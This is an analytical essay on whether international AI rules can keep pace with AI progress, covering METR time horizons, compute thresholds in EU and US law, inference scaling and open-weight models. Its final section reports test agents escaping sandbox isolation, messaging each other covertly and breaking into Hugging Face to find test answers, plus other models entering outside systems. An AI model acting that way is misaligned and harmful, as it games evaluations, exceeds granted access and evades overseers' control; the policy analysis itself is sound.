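# Does the Pacing Objection Overstate How Fast the Targets of International AI Rules Change?

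## The objection that international AI rules go out of date, and the reply

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments that states make to one another about how companies and governments may build, test, trade or use AI systems. They can be treaties, shared technical standards, or national laws that several states write to match. A common objection, called the pacing objection, is that AI changes so fast that these rules are out of date by the time they apply. People who raise it are usually thinking of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

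One reply is that international AI rules rarely apply to the test scores these critics measure, which change within months. The rules usually apply to companies, chip factories, data centers or kinds of risk, which may change over years. This can be checked against the historical record, and the answer may differ for each target.

### The case for the objection

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries, says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Agreement between states can take even longer, because their priorities and values diverge. Technical standards are not much quicker. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, Chris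 Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum complains that the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls the gap in speed probably the greatest challenge to practical and effective governance.

The European Union's AI Act is an example of how AI can change while a law is being negotiated. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems designed for specific purposes, as Tekla Emborg recounts in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released during the negotiations, and in the final weeks, in late 2023, negotiators were fighting over how to treat frontier models. This was a worse problem than a badly chosen number, because the original draft had no category for the systems in dispute. The legal scholar Gary Marchant had written of a "pacing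 problem" in 2011, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a speech in Geneva on 6 July 2026 that AI was being deployed faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people who build it. He said existing institutions developed to govern machines that follow commands and "are not ready for machines that decide" (UN text of the speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Delegates at the meeting he was opening came to discuss how to set rules, not to negotiate a treaty, according to The Straits Times' *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up*, and a second meeting would follow in 2027.

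Procedure is slow, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* that the UN's scientific panel on AI argues the basic research lawmakers would need to write good rules is lagging too. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma" because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A treaty makes acting early riskier, because a state that finds the text mistaken cannot change it alone.

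### Two measures of speed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. For most tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of this form:

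p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the human time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are numbers fitted to that model's results. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which occurs when a = b·log t. A horizon of two hours therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it works alone.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023 version) at 3.5 minutes and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 320 minutes, a rise of about ninetyfold in under three years. The doubling time is shorter for later starting points, at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The individual values are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and in March 2026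 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. By May it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable, because few of its tasks were still hard enough for the models to fail.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It presented evidence on abilities that matter for AI research and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

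The growth rate of these numbers seems to support the objection better than their levels do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that human time barely predicts difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

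Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also disputes the growth rate. He argues from company data that models handle much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than METR's chart suggests, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart had implied. If he is right, the objection is weaker but still has some force, because AI progress can be much slower than METR's curve and still be faster than lawmaking.

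The other measure is how often a new model takes the lead. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

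The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of lead, even one within the margin of error. Many of the changes also fall within one model generation, a group of frontier models of similar ability and method that developers replace in roughly a year or less. But the pace may be rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes a METR report of 5 November 2026, which estimated that scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

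If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, about thirty would do so in the four years that Meserole's lower figure gives for one technical standard. Over a two-year negotiation, the time horizon would grow about thirteenfold at METR's longest doubling time and about three hundredfold at its shortest. At either rate, a rule based on what models can do today would be out of date by the time negotiators agreed on it.

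### Target, trigger and duty

The reply begins by dividing a rule into parts that can go out of date separately. A hypothetical treaty clause might require the owner of any data center that draws more than 100 megawatts of electricity to admit international inspectors once a year. The data center is the target, which is what the rule regulates. The 100-megawatt threshold is the trigger, which determines whether the rule applies. Admitting the inspectors is the duty. If ordinary data centers came to draw more than 100 megawatts, inspectors would waste time on buildings of no interest, but states could raise the threshold without changing the target or the duty.

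With those terms the reply becomes a short argument:

1. Every rule has a target, and the target is seldom a model's score.
2. Targets change at different speeds. A model may lead for seven weeks, while a company or a factory may last for many years.
3. A rule remains usable as long as its target still exists in recognizable form and still tracks the risk that worries governments.
4. So the speed at which abilities improve does not settle how long a rule lasts.

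The conclusion follows, but it does not establish whether any particular target changes slowly. A critic can also dispute whether a target "still tracks the risk", because rapid progress in AI abilities can shift the danger elsewhere even if the target does not change.

Computing power is the clearest example. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it using large amounts of data until it performs well. Inference compute is the amount the finished model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task. Some current rules apply once a model reaches a stated amount of training compute, on the assumption that models with more of it are the ones to worry about. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model's abilities by spending more compute at inference,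 which may make these thresholds less effective.

Developers also need less compute over time to reach a fixed level of ability, a familiar trend known as improving algorithmic efficiency. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an index score of 150.0 and a training compute of about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026, scored 149.7 with about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventh as much. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and heavier use of inference compute may account for part of the difference, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it fits the trend. Even if regulators measured training compute perfectly, they could learn less from it each year about which models are dangerous.

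### Three ways a rule goes out of date

"Out of date" covers three different failures, and the invented data-center clause can suffer any of them.

The target of the rules may change. If developers learned to spread their work over hundreds of small sites, each drawing far less than 100 megawatts, there would be no large AI data centers left to inspect.

The target may also remain but no longer track the risk. Inspectors would still visit the large data centers, but a company could train an equally dangerous model in a building far below the size threshold. This failure is harder to notice than a vanished target because the inspections continue and everyone complies.

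Governments may also repeal or weaken the rule while it is still technically sound. A new government might withdraw from the treaty, or the parties might put off the inspections, even though the risk still arises in large data centers.

The pacing objection is a claim about technology, so it gains direct support when a rule's target changes or loses its connection to the risk. A repeal for political reasons doesn't directly support it, since a rule on a subject that never changed could also be repealed for such reasons. Speed can still matter indirectly, because opponents of a rule may cite the pace of AI as their reason for scrapping it, and a slow start gives them longer to organize. Such cases should be judged by whether the target still tracked the risk when the government acted.

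The distinction also affects the remedy, because lawmakers may be able to delegate the power to update a rule's trigger if only the trigger has gone out of date. Emborg describes a proposal of this kind that the European Parliament made in May 2023, during the AI Act negotiations. It would have let the Commission add, remove and amend the areas of use that count as high-risk without a full new law. She concedes that this would weaken democratic legitimacy, though Parliament or the member states' Council could block any such change. The power to update a trigger is of little help if the rule's target no longer exists, and it does nothing to stop a repeal.

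### What the record has to show

Nine sets of dated records bear on the reply. They concern:

- thresholds of training compute;
- the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision;
- chip factories, data centers and their power supply;
- export controls on computers and chips;
- the companies that build frontier models;
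- testing institutions and their benchmarks;
- duties to show that a system is safe, with the lists of severe risks that go with them;
- older controls on nuclear, chemical and missile technology;
- AI rules that governments have repealed, delayed or rewritten.

The first question in each case is how long the target continued to fit the rule-makers' description, counting from the date they described it. If it still fits, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum. The second question is how the rule failed, if it did. The target may have changed, it may have stopped being connected to the risk, or governments may have retreated from the rule for political reasons. Some rules will have failed in more than one of these ways.

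An international rule attached to that target would also require someone to count, inspect or test something, and the states that control the target would have to agree. A target may last for decades and still be a poor choice if no outsider can check it, or if the one government whose consent is essential refuses to take part.

The four to five years it took to develop the AI risk management standard are a reasonable minimum for how long a rule's target should stay the same. A target that changed sooner would be out of date before the drafters had finished.

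## Training-compute thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Several laws decide which AI models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set it at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order until his successor revoked it. These compute thresholds trigger the rules, but the targets are the models or the companies that train them, and either can stay the same even as the threshold becomes outdated.

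### Why lawmakers count training compute

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models before release must identify them before anyone can test them, and training compute is one of the few facts about a model available that early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, lists the advantages of using compute. Models trained with more of it have been more capable, in a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms.

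The simplest way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For example, ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of it for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European threshold. Another method uses the sizes of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most.

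Regulators depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the Biden order came with an independent technical way to check reported figures or find unreported training runs. An international threshold would need one, because states would be relying on figures from each other's companies.

Exceeding a compute threshold has different consequences in different places. In the EU, the law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In California, a model above 10^26 is a "frontier model", and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence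 Act* (2025). New York amended its law in 2026 but kept 10^26 in its definition of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU's threshold has not changed either. According to the National Law Review, the EU's 2026 amendments postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. On 23 November 2026, the European Commission's official text of *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

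### How many models cross a fixed line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because Epoch AI adds models to the database some months after release.

Kumar and Manning's simulation begins with all the compute used for AI worldwide, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3, the growth in their own data, and 3.4, from a study of chip supply and company spending, which they gave three times the weight. For 2025 and 2026, they assign 40% of the total to training models that are released, and for the two years after, 30%. Each year's largest model gets a random share of that training compute, between roughly 5% and 50%. The rest is divided among models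 of different sizes in the same proportions as in recent years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times to get a range of results.

They also tested a frontier-connected threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far. For instance, a regulator might announce every three months that developers must report any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing one. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

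| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The contrast is smaller than it looks because the counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while those for the moving threshold are yearly. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, compared with 15 under the moving threshold. A regulator using a fixed threshold would still have two or three times as much new work, and the amount would keep growing.

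The record so far fits the forecast. Four models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of December 2023, the month in which EU negotiators settled on that threshold. Epoch counted 24 by the end of 2024, compared with 23 in the simulation, and 30 by mid-April 2025, including two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast but inside the interval. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months, which also fits the forecast of 32 more during 2026.

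Kumar and Manning's back-test is less reassuring than they suggest. All the true counts for 2020 to 2023 fall inside their 90% intervals, but they had used data from those same years to build the simulation. Their medians are also probably too low, because the database leaves out obscure models. They warn that the totals are not the number of models the law covers, since some models never reach the European market and others came out before the duties began. Erben and colleagues projected counts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, but their intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007, which is too wide to be much use to an agency planning its staffing.

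Still, the number of models above the threshold clearly rose, which bears out the pacing objection as it applies to the threshold figure itself. The European duties took effect in August 2025, 20 months after negotiators agreed on the threshold, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. By August 2025, at least seven times as many models exceeded the threshold as when the negotiators chose it.

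### The falling cost of a given ability

If regulators looked only at those counts, they would raise the threshold. Improving algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it. Suppose the compute needed for some fixed ability falls by a factor g each year. A model that needs C operations today will need C/g^t after t years, so the requirement will have fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, that is, after

t = ln 10 / ln g

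years. With g = 3 this takes about 2.1 years, and with g = 6 about 1.3. After that time, a developer could stay just under a threshold of 10^25 and get what used to take 10^26.

Researchers know g only roughly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 5.3 and 1.8, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from less than a year and a half to nearly four years. Erben and colleagues judge that efficiency is still improving more slowly than training compute is growing, which would put g below 4 or 5, but they call the uncertainty high. Measuring g on frontier models would require repeating training runs, which is prohibitively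 expensive, and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

Comparing individual models can suggest much faster rates, but one pair of models from different companies can't establish a trend. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's sevenfold saving over GPT-5 came within eight months, which would give a g of nearly 18 if that pace continued for a year.

By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 is well over the European threshold, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% under the threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it. Neither would count as a frontier model under the American definition, which sets the threshold at 10^26. The 3% gap is far smaller than the possible error in the estimate, and the models' equal index scores do not prove that they are equally dangerous. Still, the European threshold may cause the two models to be treated differently when a regulator would have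 little reason to do so.

Erben and colleagues say that the 10^25 threshold also captures previous generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend 10^26 instead. Both errors arise because the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year, so an old model above the threshold can be weaker than a new one below it.

Some developers could also get under a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model after training, and spending more compute when the model answers. New York's law originally addressed a related method, distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's output. According to JD Supra, the law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than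 $5 million. In the EU, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore use up to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties.

No single number can correct both errors. Suppose that the largest training runs grow four- or fivefold a year, as Erben and colleagues report, and that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year. Over two years, a threshold that followed the frontier would have to rise 16- to 25-fold, while one that tracked a fixed level of ability would have to fall to a ninth of its original value. If both started from the same number, the first would then be at least 144 times the second.

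Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would use other means to deal with older abilities that now take little compute to reproduce. They fear that lowering the threshold would cover many harmless old models. On Kumar and Manning's median projections, a threshold of 10^26 would catch 17 new models in 2026, which is within that range, but 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. Raising the threshold once would keep the count in that range for another year or two.

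A threshold tied to the frontier would keep the workload steady without further votes, but Erben and colleagues see several problems with it. Developers planning a model could not be sure whether the rule would apply to it. A leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run. It would also worsen the error caused by efficiency gains, because the cutoff would rise while the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that could help someone make a weapon would not become safe because another company had trained a bigger one, though defenses might improve in the meantime.

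People who draft international agreements have not agreed on a threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which only four name thresholds. Those four would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a ban above 10^25 FLOP, a level that about thirty released models had already exceeded. Two other proposals would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and ban training only above 10^27. If states wrote any of these numbers into a treaty, they would also have to agree on how to change that number.

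### Ways to change the number, and whether anyone has used them

The AI Act provides for this problem. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require passing a new law. The article lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as possible reasons for a change. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but better hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes large runs cheaper and more common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that there is no formula. Officials must therefore decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The European Commission said in 2025 that it could change the value or add further thresholds.

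It had done neither by November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that the Commission would brief member states that September. In February 2026, a review of the threshold appeared among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes a press report on an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

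That history counts against the idea that delegation solves the problem. Experts had recommended a specific new threshold, at least two large member states wanted an increase, and the Commission could raise the threshold without a new law. Advances in the technology made the old threshold outdated, but administration and politics delayed its replacement.

The Act also allows a single model's classification to be corrected without changing the threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's abilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It may consider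 test results, the number of users and the tools the model can access. No such exemption or designation is publicly known.

Both corrections rest on the definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The legal standard therefore rises with the frontier even though the 10^25 threshold stays fixed, and the provider of an aging model could argue that the model no longer meets the definition. Because the definition is based on ability relative to the frontier instead of compute, it avoids the efficiency problem in principle. But someone has to measure ability well enough to defend the result against a company's lawyers, a task that counting compute was supposed to postpone.

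California's arrangement is weaker because the state's Department of Technology can only advise, and changing the compute threshold would take a new statute. Every year the department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Orrick sees this as a guard against the law gradually covering more companies than legislators intended. Article 51(3), by contrast, does not require a yearly review.

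New York has shown that a legislature can act quickly when it wants to. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state's amendment replaced the compute test for "large" developers, who carry the heavier duties, with a revenue test. This is the clearest revision of a compute trigger to date, and it reduced the role of compute rather than changing the threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

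Heim and Koessler (2024) accept most of these faults in the best-known defense of thresholds, a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. Instead, regulators should use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, through notification and then testing, and base the required precautions on the test results. Heim and Koessler also say that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

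On this view the number can be rough. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the result is some paperwork and perhaps an evaluation, provided the first duties are light and there are few enough models to examine. The European think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a one-dimensional number departed from the AI Act's original, technologically neutral approach. That is true, but a neutral definition would require regulators to examine every model to find out which ones it covered.

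The defense works less well for dangerous models below the threshold. These models trigger no notification, so regulators must learn of them some other way. The European Commission can then designate them, but California's department would have to persuade the legislature to rewrite the definition.

*Beyond Training* supports keeping compute thresholds as a "useful pre-screen" for highly capable models at the training stage, but argues that they do not govern what happens after training.

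## How reasoning models and AI agents changed what rules need to reach

Until September 2024, developers had improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text. That month OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, and what happens after training became much more important. Over the next two years developers found other sources of ability, published capable models for anyone to download, and built agents that did damage during testing. These changes are the best evidence for the pacing objection. A rule may easily survive rising test scores, but it is at risk of failing if ability comes from something it was not written to count, or if harm occurs before its duties begin.

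### Ability from inference compute

Most of the compute behind a model like GPT-4 went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In late 2024, employees of leading companies told reporters that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests that high-quality training text may have been running short.

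OpenAI improved o1 in two other ways. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and it let the model write out long chains of reasoning before replying. The company's own chart showed o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rising as more compute was used for either the reinforcement learning or the reasoning.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing inference with pre-training:

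effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The 0.7 figure is within the range found in earlier research, where a tenfold increase in inference compute often helped as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of extra pre-training. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and run with 10,000 times its usual inference compute. This increase of four orders of magnitude is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so the model would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26. Ord rounds this up to 10^27.

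The table shows the same calculation for smaller increases and for both ends of the research range. Each entry is the training compute, in FLOP, that a model would need to perform equally well without the extra inference.

| Inference compute | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.7 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100 times normal | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
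| 1,000 times normal | 3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 10,000 times normal | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

Even at the lowest weight, running the model with 100 times its normal inference compute would let it match a model at the European threshold, and 10,000 times would let it match one at the American threshold.

The formula has no upper limit, but real systems do. Ord says that many techniques for using extra inference reach a plateau, after which more compute does not help, and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. He adds that companies were quickly raising these plateaus, and cites a chart on which OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini. The chart compares two different models, so it does not prove that either could make use of a 10,000-fold increase by itself. Extra inference also helps most with problems whose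 answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, so a model could match a much larger one at finding software flaws and still be much worse at other work.

Cost limits the method less than one might expect. Ord approximates the compute a model uses over its lifetime, leaving out constants, as

C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, d the number of times people use it, and I the number of tokens it generates each time. His rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are N = 10^12, D = 10^13 and I = 10^3. Inference then overtakes pre-training only after D/I = 10^10 answers. A company serving the public could not afford to multiply I by 10,000 for everyone. But someone with a single important question could have the model generate trillions of tokens before the cost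 approached that of pre-training. For a regulator worried about one cyberattack or one weapon, a few very expensive answers may be the case that matters.

*Beyond Training* surveys the European threshold, the revoked Biden order and the UK's emerging code for frontier AI, and finds that none of them addresses inference. Counting inference toward a threshold is difficult because the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, but he admits that this would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut.

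Some European duties adapted faster than the trigger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, came out in July 2025, ten months after o1, which is quick by the standards of international rule-making. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that the code lists a rise in inference compute or access to new tools as a reason to evaluate a model again. But this helps only with models the Act already covers, and the provider decides whether a change is large enough to matter.

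### Inference compute used during training

Developers can also use inference to improve the next model, and Ord analyzes this separately because its effects on regulation are ambiguous. A reasoning model can generate many proofs or computer programs, keep the correct ones, and use them as training data. If a shortage of good text was limiting pre-training, this new data would allow pre-training to grow again, and thresholds based on training compute would regain some of their usefulness.

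Repeating the process many times could have a more dramatic effect. Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It began with a network that suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network found alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and ran the search again with the improved network. Within 72 hours, the program could win by 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network could play without any search at roughly the level of a human professional.

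Ord leaves open whether this will work for language models, where it may plateau quickly or take years of engineering. If it did work, the compute would count as training and the model would exceed the European threshold. But in Ord's reading, the threshold brings oversight only when a company deploys the model. That would be too late, because the company could already have greatly improved its best system without any outsider knowing.

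Training runs kept growing after 2024, although some researchers predicted when o1 appeared that large-scale training would end. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 24 times its figure for GPT-4, though it labels the Grok estimate speculative. A large training run therefore remained a reason for regulators to look closely at a model. Their problem was that a small training run had become weaker evidence that a model was harmless.

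### Capable models in more hands

A company releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the company can monitor its use and cut off access.

Since January 2026, Epoch has found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. The gap is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier Epoch measurement, the gap was three months and 7 points.

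The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* (2026) compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch's figure by that factor would give a lag of seven or eight months. This comparison could overstate the gap, however, because researchers often run open models through outside services that may degrade their performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. All of these lags are far shorter than the four to five years it took to write one international standard.

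Many of these models are also below the training-compute thresholds. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index and was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, which is over the European threshold, scored 126 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that other recent open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai used between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and they scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4.

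Distillation may explain part of this, because it spares a company some of the expensive work of developing the same ability. Epoch's figures measure only how far the open models lag, so they don't show how much distillation contributes.

Ord thinks that heavier use of inference could make open-weight models less dangerous. If a model needs enormous amounts of compute for each difficult answer, someone who downloads its weights, or steals them if the model is closed, still can't afford to use it at scale. But distillation can train another model to achieve similar results with less reasoning, so rule-makers can't count on inference costs to contain an ability for long.

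### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had reduced their safeguards and placed them in isolated computing environments that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models got around the isolation, passed messages to one another through an internal system, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

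OpenAI attributes most of this activity to a research model that it never intended to release. It says the agents mainly responsible were using extremely large amounts of reasoning effort, so the incident resulted partly from the shift to inference compute. No person had told them to attack another company.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity and five days before OpenAI announced its own involvement. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet and use the improvised message system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organizations'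 systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

A rule that requires safety testing before release would not have prevented the attack, which began during that kind of testing. A duty to publish information at release would not have helped either, since OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved. Kwon and Casper had pointed out this weakness six months earlier. California and New York require a public transparency report only when a developer makes a new frontier model available to someone else. Both states also require large developers to assess the risks of using models internally and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. But neither state defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a fresh review of those assessments.

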